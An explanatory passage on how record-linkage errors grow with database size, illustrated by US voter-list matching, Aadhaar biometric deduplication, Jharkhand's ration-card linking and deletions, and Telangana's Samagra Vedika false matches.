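In deduplication, the number of possible false matches also grows much faster than the list. Each of *n* records can pair with *n* − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A list of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, and a list of a million has about 500 billion. A list ten times as long has about 100 times as many pairs, but probably only about ten times as many real duplicates.

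Matching two lists has the same difficulty. *Scaling Bayesian Probabilistic Record Linkage with Post-Hoc Blocking* (McVeigh, Spahn and Murray, 2020) links Californian voter registers from the 1930s, each with over 260,000 records. Two files of 260,000 records make about 68 billion pairs, but if neither contains duplicates, at most 260,000 of those pairs can be true matches.

Suppose two different people have a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a full name and birth date, and a list contains one real duplicate per 1,000 records. If an agency flags every pair that agrees on both fields, and all the real duplicates do agree, it gets these results:

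| Records | Pairs | Real duplicates | Coincidences | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 5 billion | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 million | 500 billion | 1,000 | 500 | 67% |
| 10 million | 50 trillion | 10,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| 100 million | 5 quadrillion | 100,000 | 5 million | 2% |

A rule that works well in a one-district pilot could therefore fail badly nationwide, even with the same software and equally good records. Blocking doesn't prevent this, because two strangers with the same name and birth date will usually be in the same block. To keep the share of correct flags steady as the list grows, the agency needs more identifying information or a stricter threshold.

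### Crosscheck and American voters

In *One Person, One Vote*, Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) estimated how many people voted twice in the 2012 US presidential election. They started with a commercial national file of 126 million vote records, then dropped seven states with unreliable data and everyone whose recorded birthday was the first of a month, since many of those dates are placeholders. Among the remaining 104 million records, 763,133 pairs shared a first name, last name and birth date.

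The researchers then estimated how many of these pairs were coincidences. For example, 100 voters named Michael Johnson who were born in 1970 form 4,950 pairs. If birthdays were spread evenly over the year, 13 or 14 of those pairs would be expected to share one. Goel and colleagues did this calculation for each combination of name and birth year, and also allowed for uneven birthdays, since women called June, for instance, are often born in June. Subtracting the expected coincidences from the observed pairs left 21,724 apparent double votes, so about 97% of the pairs were two different people.

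An earlier method, applied to the same records, gives an estimate of about 200,000 double votes, which is far too high, mainly because the method ignores how names go in and out of fashion. People who share a first name tend to be close in age, so they are more likely to share a birth date.

Two different voters shared a name and birth date in only about one of every 7 billion pairs. But the sample contained about 5.4 quadrillion pairs, so roughly 741,000 of them matched by coincidence.

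The estimate, scaled up to all 129 million voters, was about one double vote per 4,000. The true rate may be lower, because some apparent double votes are clerical errors. In one case, a man seemed to have voted in both North and South Carolina because his mother had signed next to his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that if clerks wrongly recorded 1.3% of registrations, this would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. They checked poll books in Philadelphia and found that 1% of people who hadn't voted had an electronic record of voting. If that rate were typical of the country, the estimate would fall to about one in 13,000.

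Some states were already acting on such matches. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states, compared voter lists and reported every pair of registrations in different states that shared a first name, last name and birth date. In 2012 it handled more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million.

Goel and colleagues obtained the 100,140 pairs that Crosscheck had sent to Iowa that year. Iowa withheld the voters' Social Security numbers but indicated whether the last four digits agreed. Two strangers have about a one in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so comparing them was a good test of whether both records belonged to the same person. Both records included these digits in 34,900 of the pairs.

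Crosscheck's accuracy depended on what a state wanted to find. The digits agreed in 74% of the 34,900 pairs, so most flags identified someone registered in two states. But only seven of these people, or about one for every 5,000 flags, had a vote recorded under both registrations. Among the 1,483 pairs in which both registrations had a recorded vote, 99.5% belonged to two different people.

An Indiana law required local registrars to cancel an Indiana registration if a newer one in another state had the same name and birth date. In the Iowa data, among pairs with matching digits, 2,542 people had voted using only their older registration. Cancelling the older registration in each pair would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented. Nearly all of these pairs were correctly linked, but the older registration was not always the abandoned one. Some states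 update the registration date whenever a record changes, and people sometimes move back to a state where they had registered years before.

Matching on name and birth date alone would be worse, because the cancellations would also affect strangers. On the same counts, it would put about 800 legitimate votes at risk for every double vote. Officials often couldn't have checked the digits, because at least one record lacked them in 65% of the flagged pairs.

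Iowa and its partner states may be atypical, as may the pairs with known digits. But even if double voting were ten times as common, the policy would put about 36 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote prevented.

A welfare agency that looks for people claiming in two states can link a person's records correctly and still flag them wrongly, because one of the claims may have already ended. To know how many of its flags are right, the agency needs to know how many people actually draw benefits in two states at once.

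Requiring a minimum match probability would help if the probabilities were reliable. Goel and colleagues note that researchers linking voter files have set the minimum between 0.75 and 0.95. Two vote records that shared a name and birth date had less than a 0.05 probability of belonging to the same person, so a well-calibrated system using only those fields would have flagged nobody. But Goel and colleagues also cite evidence that linkage models make more errors when true matches are rare.

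### Aadhaar and the fingerprints of a billion people

Fingerprints and iris scans distinguish people far better than names do, but in a large enough population, some people's scans will still match someone else's by chance. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) issues residents a 12-digit number called Aadhaar, which agencies accept as proof of identity for benefits. Many families later had to link their numbers to their ration cards. Before issuing a number, UIDAI compares the applicant's ten fingerprints and two irises with those of everyone already in its database. A false match could leave the applicant without a number.

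UIDAI's *Role of Biometric Technology in Aadhaar Enrollment*, released in January 2012, gave two error rates, measured when the database held 84 million people:

- The false positive identification rate was 0.057%. This is the share of new people whom the system falsely matches to at least one person in the database.
- The false negative identification rate was 0.035%. This is the share of duplicate applications that the system misses.

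The first rate came from 2,309 errors in 4 million searches, and the second from 11 errors in 32,000, according to slides by UIDAI's head of technology, Srikanth Nadhamuni (*Measurement of Very Large Scale Biometric Systems*). Both rates are low, but neither directly measures how many flags were correct. Deccan Herald's *Enrolment failure rate minimal* wrongly reported that a false positive rate of 0.057% meant 99.94% of the duplicates returned by the system were correct.

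UIDAI also estimated that 0.5% of applications were duplicates. At that rate, out of a million applications, the system would rightly flag about 4,998 of the 5,000 duplicates and wrongly flag about 567 new people, so about 90% of its flags would be right. UIDAI had staff review false matches so that no one would be denied a number because of them, and it expected about 570 such cases a day at its peak rate of a million applications a day.

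### Mathews's extrapolation

UIDAI planned to enrol 1.2 billion people, about 14 times as many as were in the database it had tested. Hans Verghese Mathews, of India's Centre for Internet & Society, estimated what would happen to the error rate in a 2016 article in *Economic and Political Weekly*, and restated the calculation in a follow-up note (Mathews (2016), *A request for specifics*). Let ξ (xi) be the chance that the system matches two different people, and *k* the number of people already in the database. If the errors are independent, the chance that a new person falsely matches at least one of them is

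1 − (1 − ξ)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The false-match rate that UIDAI measured with 84 million people enrolled implies that ξ is about one in 145 billion, so a coincidental match between two people is about 20 times rarer than it is for American voters' names and birth dates. But with 1.2 billion people in the database, the chance of a false match for the next applicant rises to about 0.8%. Adding up the chances for everyone who enrols gives about ξ*n*(*n* − 1)/2, or 4.9 million false matches. Since each involves two people, Mathews estimated that about one person in 122 would be part of a false match. These figures are for the system's output before manual review.

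If 0.5% of applications were still duplicates by then, a false match rate of 0.8% would make about 62% of flags wrong, compared with 10% when the database held 84 million.

UIDAI's *Erring on Aadhaar* (2016) replied that Mathews had made "serious mathematical errors" and that the problem was "non-existent". In a second reply, which Mathews reproduces, UIDAI objected to extrapolating from a single data point, especially for a system that combines several biometrics. It also said its review process ensured that nobody was denied a number because of a false match. Prakash (2016), a colleague of Mathews, pointed out that UIDAI had itself reported that the false positive rate "grows linearly with the database size", although it expected the rate to remain manageable.

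Mathews's algebra is sound, but his assumption of independence may not hold. If a small group of people with worn fingerprints causes most of the false matches, the rate will grow more slowly than he predicted, because the same people will be matched repeatedly. UIDAI may also have improved the software or tightened its threshold as the database grew.

Later figures suggest that at least as many cases needed review as Mathews feared. *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India*, a 2021 report by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, records that UIDAI had issued 8.9 million numbers through manual deduplication by March 2019. Some of these people may have needed manual review for reasons other than a false match, but the figure makes it hard to argue that false matches were not a problem. It also supports UIDAI's argument that manual review gave numbers to people whom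 the software would have refused.

We don't know how many people the reviewers wrongly turned away. UIDAI told India's Supreme Court that it had rejected 69.1 million applications as biometric duplicates by March 2018 (*Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India* (2018)). It said that many came from people who had reapplied because their card was late or lost. If so, duplicates made up roughly 5% of applications rather than 0.5%, which would make the flags much more reliable. Even if all 4.9 million of Mathews's false matches had ended in rejection, they would account for about 7% of the rejections.

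When the petitioners asked how many field checks had confirmed that rejected applications were duplicates or false, UIDAI mentioned none. It argued that genuine people could apply again and that no one rejected as a duplicate had complained (*Justice K.S.Puttaswamy(Retd) vs Union Of India*). This is fairly weak evidence. Reapplying would help someone whose first scan was poor, but a person whose fingerprints closely resembled a stranger's might well be rejected again. UIDAI later told the auditor about a "whitelisting" process for genuine people whom deduplication had denied a number.

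The missed matches also exceeded UIDAI's forecast. In 2012 it expected to issue only a few thousand duplicate numbers while enrolling the whole country. By November 2019 it had cancelled nearly 475,000, according to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India. Even 69.1 million duplicate applications would have produced only about 24,000 missed matches at the published rate. UIDAI blamed poor-quality biometrics. Some of the duplicates may also have belonged to children under five, because UIDAI doesn't use biometrics to deduplicate them.

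UIDAI has since developed a new system. *Towards Billion-scale Multi-modal Biometric Search* (Koner, Naik and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of it on adults, using 220 million records from UIDAI's database. The system missed 0.3% of duplicates at a false positive identification rate of 0.5%. Both rates are well above those of 2012, but the tests used different people and databases, so this doesn't show that the new system is worse. The full database now holds 1.55 billion records, partly because UIDAI doesn't delete the records of people who have died. If the threshold stayed the same and errors were independent, searching all of them would raise the false positive rate to about 3.5%.

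## What happened when ration cards had to be linked to Aadhaar?

A family whose members all have Aadhaar numbers can still lose its food rations if nobody has linked those numbers to its ration card. In 2016 the eastern Indian state of Jharkhand began to require that link for rations. The state introduced the requirement in random order across much of its territory, so the effects are unusually well measured.

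The rations come from the Public Distribution System (PDS), which sells subsidised grain through more than 527,000 shops. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) puts the system's cost at about 1% of India's GDP. Most households on the ration list are entitled to 5 kg of grain a month for each member. The poorest households get 35 kg regardless of size, according to Down To Earth's *Control and delete*. At the time, subsidised rice cost 3 rupees a kilogram, and the subsidy was worth 80–90% of the market price.

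That price gap gives shop dealers a reason to sell the grain elsewhere. By one estimate, 42% of the grain in 2011–12 never reached the people it was meant for. Officials hoped fingerprint checks would stop dealers from drawing grain in the names of people who didn't exist or hadn't come to collect it.

### Where the link can fail

Officials first have to seed the card, which means attaching the Aadhaar number of at least one household member to it. In Jharkhand, families had this done at special camps or at a government office. If nobody seeds the card, the state can't link the family to its Aadhaar records. If a clerk types the wrong number, the card may be linked to a stranger. The database then shows the card as seeded, but the shop's machine will compare the family's fingerprints with the stranger's.

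The next possible failure is at the shop. The dealer enters the ration card number, and the machine lists the members whose Aadhaar numbers are seeded to that card. One of them places a finger on the scanner, and the machine checks the print against that person's record in the central Aadhaar database. Coincidental matches are a minor concern because the print is compared with only one person's record, instead of the billion that UIDAI searches when it enrols someone. The danger for claimants is a missed match, when the machine fails to match the right person's print.

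After three failed attempts, the cardholder could ask for a one-time password by text message. This required a phone number linked to their Aadhaar record, and Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022), in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India’s Welfare Programs*, point out that few ration users have a reliable number that is correctly linked. About 15% of Jharkhand's shops had machines that worked offline and stored the fingerprint without checking it on the spot.

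The last failure is deletion, in which the state removes an unlinked card from the ration list. The family then has to get a new card, whereas a family turned away by the scanner may succeed the next day or the next month.

At each of these points the state is searching for proof that the claimant is real, so a missed match is the error that wrongly excludes people. (Some states also check ration lists against tax and vehicle records, where false matches do the damage.)

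### The Jharkhand experiment

Muralidharan and colleagues worked with the state government to randomise the order in which 132 sub-districts received the fingerprint machines. Shops in 87 of them began using the machines from August 2016, and those in the other 45 waited until April and May 2017. The researchers drew a panel of 3,840 beneficiaries from the ration list and asked what they had received between January and March 2017, when most of the second group still had no machines. They compared the answers with government records of the grain sent to each shop. The study appeared in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

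The average effects were small. The machines did not save the government money or reduce leakage, which is the gap between the value of the goods sent to shops and the value that beneficiaries receive. The average household received about as much as before, but its cost of getting grain, in time and money, rose by 7 rupees a month from a base of 41. Wasted trips doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 per household per month.

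But the average does not show that some households lost their entire ration. The chance that a household received nothing in a given month rose by 2.4 percentage points. That chance was already 15% in the sub-districts without machines, so the PDS was failing many people even without fingerprint checks.

The losses were much larger among the 23% of households with no Aadhaar number seeded to their card before the machines arrived.

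| | No number seeded | At least one number seeded |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly value received without machines | Rs 390 | Rs 509 |
| Effect of machines on that value | −Rs 49 | No change |
| Effect on the chance of receiving anything | −10 points | −2.3 points (not statistically significant) |

A 10-point drop among 23% of households is a 2.3-point drop across all households, which is nearly the entire average effect. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that missing links between ration cards and Aadhaar were the main cause of exclusion. The effects were no worse in areas with weak mobile signals, although the researchers, like many critics, had thought poor coverage might be a problem.

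From these results they estimate that the fingerprint requirement caused 296,000 people to lose their rations. They multiplied 2.4% by the 12.3 million beneficiaries in the sub-districts with machines and in seven further districts that the sample was designed to represent. The estimate is quite uncertain because the standard error on the 2.4 points is 1.4, which gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to about 630,000 people. The effect on unseeded households is much better established, since it is about four times its standard error.

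### How much harm did failed fingerprints do?

The experiment provides less evidence about people whose cards were properly seeded but whose fingerprints the scanner didn't recognise. Among seeded households, the estimated probability of receiving anything fell by 2.3 percentage points. This could be due to chance, but if real, it would affect more people than its size suggests, because more than three-quarters of households were seeded.

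Other evidence suggests that such failures were common enough to matter. In Article 14's *Foraging To Fill Gaps In Food Security Net*, a ration user in Jharkhand said that "a day is lost" when the computer doesn't recognise a fingerprint. The economist Jean Drèze and three co-authors surveyed 890 households in 32 Jharkhand villages in June 2017 and found that the checks caused exclusion and inconvenience, particularly for widows, the elderly and manual workers. Their survey had no randomised comparison group, so it is better evidence of who struggled than of how many people lost grain because of the machines.

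Drèze and co-authors report that dealers sometimes told a cardholder that the fingerprint check had failed when it had succeeded. The machine would then record a successful transaction, the dealer could keep the grain, and the cardholder would blame the scanner. Official counts of failed checks therefore can't include everyone who tried a check and went home without grain.

Even households that were matched correctly could receive too little food. Dealers commonly take a cut from each household's ration, a practice known locally as *katauti*. The fingerprint machines can identify who comes to the shop, but they can't weigh the grain that person takes home. Muralidharan and colleagues compared their survey with the machines' records and found that households had often signed with a fingerprint for more grain than they said they had received.

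### Reconciliation of grain stocks

In July 2017, Jharkhand started using the machines' records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, a process called reconciliation. Previously, the state had sent every shop enough for all its registered households each month, regardless of how much the dealer had distributed before. Now it subtracted the grain that, according to the records, the dealer should still have.

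Suppose a dealer distributes 85% of the grain he receives each month for eight months. On paper he then has 120% of a month's supply left over, so the state sends him nothing the next month. His customers can still get their rations that month if he has kept the leftover grain, but not if he has sold it.

Many dealers had sold the undistributed grain. In the areas that received machines early, the state held the average shop responsible for 7,715 kg of it, about a month's supply. In the first month of reconciliation, the value of rice and wheat sent to these areas fell by 37%. About a third of that reduction came out of what households received, and the share of households receiving nothing rose by 13 percentage points. In the areas that received machines later, where shops had built up smaller balances on paper, that share rose by 4.3 percentage points.

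Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that 1.2 to 1.7 million people lost their rations in that first month because of reconciliation. The range depends on whether the seven districts outside the experiment received their machines early or late. Adding the 0.3 million excluded by the fingerprint requirement gives their headline figure of 1.5 to 2 million.

Linkage errors therefore did not cause most of that total. A family with a correctly seeded card and perfect fingerprints could still get no grain in July 2017 because the state had misjudged how much grain the shop held. Citing the full 2 million as the number of people excluded by failed Aadhaar links overstates that number several times over.

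The two causes might overlap. Drèze and co-authors give the example of a widow whose fingerprints don't work. Before reconciliation, the dealer might give her rice anyway, since it cost him nothing. Afterwards, the state would treat that rice as still in his shop and deduct it from his next delivery, so he would have good reason to refuse her. Reconciliation could therefore make a missed match more harmful. But this was probably a small part of the total, because the losses were concentrated where dealers had large balances from previous months.

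The state suspended the policy after four months of complaints from dealers and households, and reintroduced it in August 2018.

### The deleted cards

Meanwhile, Jharkhand was also deleting ration cards. In March 2017, the state's chief secretary announced that all cards not linked to Aadhaar would become void on 5 April, and that nearly 300,000 were already invalid. In September the government listed the cancellation of "fake ration cards" among its achievements.

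Muralidharan and colleagues checked how many of the deleted cards were fake. In the ten districts of their study, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, or 6% of all cards. This was three times the share it had deleted in the previous two years. The state deleted 36% of cards not linked to Aadhaar but only 2% of linked cards. The researchers' sample contained 213 deleted cards. The Wire reported that only 26 of these were fake and the other 187 (88%) belonged to real households.

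With a sample of 213, the true share could plausibly be between about 83% and 92%. If 88% is right, the state deleted the cards of roughly 127,000 real households in these districts.

This result is less surprising given that the researchers found at most 3% of ration cards in their sample belonged to households that didn't exist. If the state deletes 6% of cards when at most 3% are fake, at least half of the deleted cards must belong to real households, however carefully officials choose them. A missing Aadhaar number was also a poor basis for choosing. Cards without one were more likely to be fake than linked cards, but most belonged to real people who hadn't completed the link. These households were on average poorer and less educated than the rest.

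The survey team classified a household as a "ghost", rather than real, if they couldn't find it after at least two attempts and two neighbours confirmed that no such household existed. A real household could still have been ineligible, for instance because it had become too well off or already had another card. The survey didn't test eligibility, so it doesn't support The Wire's claim that the 88% were also "qualified to receive subsidised rations".

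Still, most of these households probably did qualify. Drèze and co-authors argue that most rural households in Jharkhand are eligible, and that the deletions had little to do with eligibility. This seems right insofar as officials were deleting cards for lack of an Aadhaar number, which is not evidence of a family's income. The exact number of wrongful exclusions is unknown, but the deletions would look accurate only if a very high share of these unusually poor households were ineligible.

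According to Drèze and co-authors, the state didn't tell cardholders that it had cancelled their cards or why, and never published a list. Down To Earth visited Sarhua, a Jharkhand village where eight of the 80 families had lost their cards.

The best-known case is that of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died on 28 September 2017. Neighbours and activists said that she had been asking for rice and that her family had none because the ration shop had turned them away. The government attributed her death to malaria, but The Wire reported that the state's food minister confirmed that officials had cancelled the family's card because it was not linked to Aadhaar.

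It isn't clear how many cards Jharkhand deleted. Drèze and co-authors found official figures for 2017 ranging from 300,000 to 1.16 million. IndiaSpend's *In India's Second Poorest State, Govt Efforts To Curb Hunger Are Failing* cites data presented to Parliament that put the number of fake cards deleted between 2013 and 2017 at 453,000 in Jharkhand and 27.5 million across India.

In a later answer to the upper house of parliament (Rajya Sabha, 2022), the government said that states had cancelled about 42.8 million "bogus" cards since 2014. It explained that states review their lists for ineligible, duplicate or bogus cards and verify them according to their own norms. The total therefore combines three different problems. We can't use the Jharkhand figure of 88% to estimate how many of the 42.8 million cards were real, because other states may have checked more carefully or had more fakes.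 But it is a good reason not to treat the number of deleted cards as a measure of fraud.

### What the researchers disagree about

Drèze and co-authors argued in 2017 that fingerprint checks in Jharkhand caused "pain without gain". Muralidharan and colleagues mostly agree about the checks. Both groups found more exclusion, higher costs for households and no fall in leakage. They also agree that most of the deleted cards belonged to real people. In a series of articles in 2020, they disputed whether reconciliation changes the "pain without gain" conclusion.

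Muralidharan and colleagues say that it partly does. Leakage fell once the state began reconciling stocks, which the fingerprint records made possible. They think most of the harm came from the way the state managed the change. It could have ignored dealers' balances from earlier months and counted only the grain they received from then on. The researchers compared early and late areas to predict what would have happened to a shop with no earlier balance. They estimated that reconciliation would have cut leakage by 77% without reducing what households received.

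Drèze and co-authors have several objections:

- The fall in leakage was not an experimental result. Reconciliation began everywhere in the same month, so the researchers had to compare outcomes with the previous trend.
- It was temporary. Dealers handed over some of the grain they had kept from earlier months, which recovered past losses without stopping new ones. By the fourth month, leakage was above its earlier trend.
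- Households paid for much of it. Over the four months, 49% of the reduction in grain sent to the early areas came out of their rations.
- The clean-slate prediction is "very speculative", because it extrapolates from noisy data with a statistical method whose validity they doubt.

The first three objections are strong, and some rest on figures in Muralidharan and colleagues' own paper. The last is fair as a warning, but the prediction is better supported than it sounds. About 15% of shops had balances below a tenth of a month's supply, so the researchers had data on shops that were close to starting from zero. It also makes sense that dealers would pass on less harm if the state didn't demand grain they no longer had.

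Drèze and co-authors also seem to be right that reconciliation needs reliable sales records, but that these don't have to come from Aadhaar fingerprints. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that the state could in principle have authenticated the records in some other way. So even if reconciliation works well in the long run, its benefits don't by themselves justify refusing grain to people who fail a fingerprint check.

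The critics also dispute that a state must choose between reducing corruption and reducing exclusion. They estimate that 80–85% of Jharkhand's ration grain did not reach the intended recipients in the 2000s. Leakage had fallen to about 20% by early 2017 in areas without fingerprint machines. They credit reforms such as computerised records, wider coverage and better public knowledge of entitlements, which helped claimants as well as reducing theft.

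### Andhra Pradesh and manual override

The southern state of Andhra Pradesh had better results with similar technology. It used biometric smartcards to pay pensions and the wages of workers in a public employment scheme. Muralidharan and colleagues studied that programme too, in a large randomised experiment, and found that it reduced leakage and improved service for recipients.

An important difference was that Andhra Pradesh allowed officials to pay people who had no card or whose check failed. Officials could take a fingerprint on paper, or have a trusted local official vouch for the recipient. Two years after the smartcards arrived, fewer than half of payments were biometrically authenticated. In Jharkhand, over 90% of households said their shop was checking fingerprints after only six months, and families whose card was not linked to Aadhaar had no effective way to bypass the machine.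 In surveys, 93% of respondents in Andhra Pradesh had a favourable opinion of the reform, compared with 44% in Jharkhand.

Andhra Pradesh made fraud harder without authenticating everyone, and leakage fell. Corrupt officials could still use manual override to keep paying themselves in the names of people who don't exist, and presumably some did.

We can't attribute the whole difference to overrides, though. Andhra Pradesh paid cash rather than distributing grain and introduced the cards over several years, and Jharkhand has one of India's weaker state administrations. The fraud also differed. In Andhra Pradesh, much of the money had gone to ghosts and to people who hadn't done any work, which identity checks can catch. Jharkhand had few ghosts, so there was little fraud of this kind to catch.

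Krishna district, also in Andhra Pradesh, is a closer comparison because its ration shops used Aadhaar itself. Muralidharan and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found few reports of people losing rations there because of failed authentication, and attributed this to several available override mechanisms. This suggests that Aadhaar checks can work in ration shops if people can still get their rations after a failed match, although the study was not an experiment.

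India's Supreme Court also recognised the need for a fallback in 2018, when it allowed governments to require Aadhaar for benefits. By then, more than 99% of ration cards in Jharkhand's study areas had a seeded number, which left far fewer families exposed to the problem the experiment had found. But that percentage is partly due to the deletions, because each time the state removes an unseeded card, the share of remaining cards that are seeded rises without anyone being linked.

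### Re-verification and inactive cards in 2026

If the main problem is fake households, the state could verify the ration-card list every few years, as Muralidharan and colleagues suggest, instead of checking a fingerprint at every sale. India now has a process for verifying the list, called e-KYC (electronic "know your customer"), in which people on a ration card confirm their identity against Aadhaar, usually with a biometric scan.

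The central government has combined e-KYC with a new test of whether households use their cards. *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported in late September that cardholders would have three months to reactivate their cards by verifying their eligibility through e-KYC. The first phase covers cards that nobody has used for six months. According to Mathrubhumi (2026), a Malayalam-language newspaper, the government aims to prevent irregularities and remove fake and ineligible cards.

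Madhyamam (2026), another Malayalam newspaper, expected the freeze to cover about 600,000 cards and 1.6 million people in the southern state of Kerala alone. If cards elsewhere cover as many people each, 15.8 million cards would cover about 42 million people. Hindustan Times' *Keralam seeks extension of deadline for ration card e-KYC* (2026) reported that by 23 October the state was asking for more time to complete e-KYC.

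This procedure is better than Jharkhand's in 2017 because the freeze is temporary and there is a stated way to undo it. Six months without a purchase is also more relevant evidence than a missing Aadhaar number. Many of these cards may belong to people who have died, moved away or stopped needing subsidised grain.

But the Jharkhand survey shows that households with unused ration cards can still need the food. When the researchers asked households why they never collected their rations, only 1% said they didn't need them. The others had tried and failed, or hadn't tried because they didn't expect to succeed. Those answers are from 2017 and from one poor state, so they may not describe the households that the freeze affects now.

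The remedy may also fail the people who need it most. For example, a shop's scanner might never recognise a widow's worn fingerprints. The system would then record no purchases, and after six months her card would count as inactive. To reactivate it, she would have to prove her identity through e-KYC. If that required another fingerprint scan, she would probably fail again, and the state would have treated one problem with her fingers as two independent signs that her card is fake. An iris scan, a face scan or a visit from an official could let her prove her identity without fingerprints.

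When the three months end, the government will be able to count the cards that nobody reactivated, but it would be a mistake to report them all as fake. Some will belong to households that don't exist, while others may belong to families who didn't hear about the deadline or failed the check. The government could tell them apart with the method used in Jharkhand, by drawing a random sample of the disabled cards and looking for the families.

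Jharkhand seems to have become somewhat more careful. Reporter Post's *Jharkhand Cracks Down on Over 8 Lakh Fake Ration Card Holders* describes a drive in which officials send notices to suspected cardholders and cancel a card only if the explanation is unsatisfactory. Another 21,750 apparent duplicates were awaiting physical checks. But a wrongly flagged family now risks more than before, because anyone who loses their card must also repay the market value of the grain with interest and may face prosecution.

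The drive also flagged 12,284 single-person cards whose holder was recorded as over 100 or under 18. Some of these cards are probably fake or belong to people who have died. But a holder can also appear to be over 100 because a clerk typed 1915 instead of 1951, and an orphan under 18 may well be the only person on a card.

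## Why did Telangana's Samagra Vedika take food rations from eligible families?

Some eligible families in Telangana, a southern state of about 30 million people, lost their rations because software called Samagra Vedika linked them to the records of somebody richer. The software searches for disqualifying facts, so a false match can exclude people who qualify. In Jharkhand, the error was a missing link, because officials hadn't connected families to a record that proved who they were.

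### What Samagra Vedika links

Posidex Technologies built the system in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who used it to profile people of interest. According to the Pulitzer Center, the state tried it on food rations the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018.

The Government of India's *Data “Of the People, By the People, For the People”*, a chapter of the Economic Survey for 2018–19, presented Samagra Vedika as a model. According to the chapter, the system joined about 25 government datasets on crimes, assets, utilities, subsidies, education, taxes and identity, then linked each person to their spouse, siblings, parents and "other known associates". The Pulitzer Center later reported that the system used up to 30 databases.

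The name and address that the chapter calls the "common identifier" across these datasets do not reliably identify a person, since many people share a name and clerks write the same address in different ways. Amnesty International studied a presentation that the state had given to the World Bank and concluded that the system also seems to use date of birth, phone number and father's name. Only some of the databases hold these extra fields. In the earlier car search example, agreement on the father's name raised the chance that a link was right from about 1% to 89%. The software can't use that evidence when a database has no fathers' names. The system's field weights and match threshold are secret.

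Telangana gives ration cards to families with an annual income below 150,000 rupees in rural areas or 200,000 rupees in cities, unless they have a four-wheeled vehicle, a regular job or a business. When an official looks up a claimant, the software searches the linked databases. If it finds a close enough match to the record of someone who fails one of these rules, it flags the claimant as ineligible.

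The Economic Survey chapter uses car ownership to explain why governments should link data. In its hypothetical example, a car owner draws subsidised food because nobody has connected the vehicle register to the ration list. The chapter adds that linking can correct wrongful exclusions "in the same way". To do that, an agency would have to search for poor families missing from the list, but Telangana used its ration check to look for reasons to refuse people.

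Officially, a person still made the decision. The rules required physical verification, and an official could overrule the software, but had to give reasons and evidence only when disagreeing with it. In The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*, a reporter who visited three states recounts that officials simply rejected anyone the algorithm declared rich, because "people lie and hide their wealth".

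### Syed Ali and Syed Hyder Ali

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a local business in Hyderabad and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw. The government had listed the family as below the poverty line, which entitled the couple to up to 12 kg of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, compared with a market price of about 40 rupees.

The state cancelled the family's card in 2016, and it isn't clear why. Bee applied to renew it, and officials left the application undecided for four years. They rejected it in 2021, while her husband, Syed Ali, was ill with the mouth cancer that killed him, because the family supposedly owned a four-wheeled vehicle. Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched him with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car.

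Software could easily make this mistake. On Jaro's measure of text similarity, "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" score about 0.86, almost the same as "Smith" and the typing error "Snith". Samagra Vedika may use a different measure, but any matcher for Indian records has to tolerate missing parts of names, because the same man may well be Syed Hyder Ali in one register and Syed Ali in another. That tolerance is safe only if other fields distinguish one man from another. In Siasat.com's *Hyderabad* (2022), S. Q. Masood, an activist at the Hyderabad non-profit ASEEM, blamed weak use of those fields, arguing that the algorithm will treat two people as one if they share a name and live in the same locality.

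Bee had to prove that her family did not own a car, which is difficult because people who have never owned a car have no document to prove it. With ASEEM's help, she found the vehicle's registration number and then its real owner. Few claimants could do that alone, and they couldn't start unless someone told them which vehicle the software had found.

The officials accepted that the algorithm had made an error, but told Bee that she still couldn't have a card because her family's total income was over the limit. The Pulitzer Center reports that this was also untrue, and that she qualified on several other grounds, including being a widow and over 60. The officials' calculation isn't public. They may have counted the earnings of relatives who live with her, or relied on a mistaken income record or a second false match. In January 2024 she was still waiting, more than seven years after losing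 the card.

Correcting the source data would not have helped Bee, because the error was in the link between two accurate records. The vehicle register correctly showed that Syed Hyder Ali owned a car, and the ration records correctly showed that Syed Ali was poor. The Economic Survey chapter mentions a safeguard that lets each department change only its own fields, so the vehicle department can't alter education data. This protects records from tampering, but it doesn't help in a case like Bee's, where neither department has a faulty entry to change.

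Another Hyderabad woman, Maher Bee, applied for a card in 2018. Three years later the state refused her for "possessing a four-wheeler". Her family rents its home and owns no car, and polio has left her husband unable to drive one. She took the state to the High Court of Telangana, which said in November 2023 that she was eligible for a card whenever the government next issued new ones. In the meantime she was buying what she said was the same rice from dealers who had diverted it from the scheme, and paying 10 rupees a kilogram instead of 3.

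### What "less than five percent" could mean

The state has said that Samagra Vedika links a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5% of cases, and that it has corrected most of those errors. How serious that error rate is depends on what counts as a case.

Telangana had 8.97 million ration cards when it became a state in 2014, according to a minister quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana* (2025). An error rate of 5% would mean almost 450,000 wrongly flagged families if it applies to every card the system checks, or about 95,000 if it applies only to deleted cards. The claim also covers only vehicles and houses, so it excludes false matches to a stranger's job or business.

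The state has also said that the technology "never misses the right match" while producing the fewest false positives. A matcher could do both only if different people's records never looked alike, but the two Syeds' records did.

### What the court-ordered checks measured

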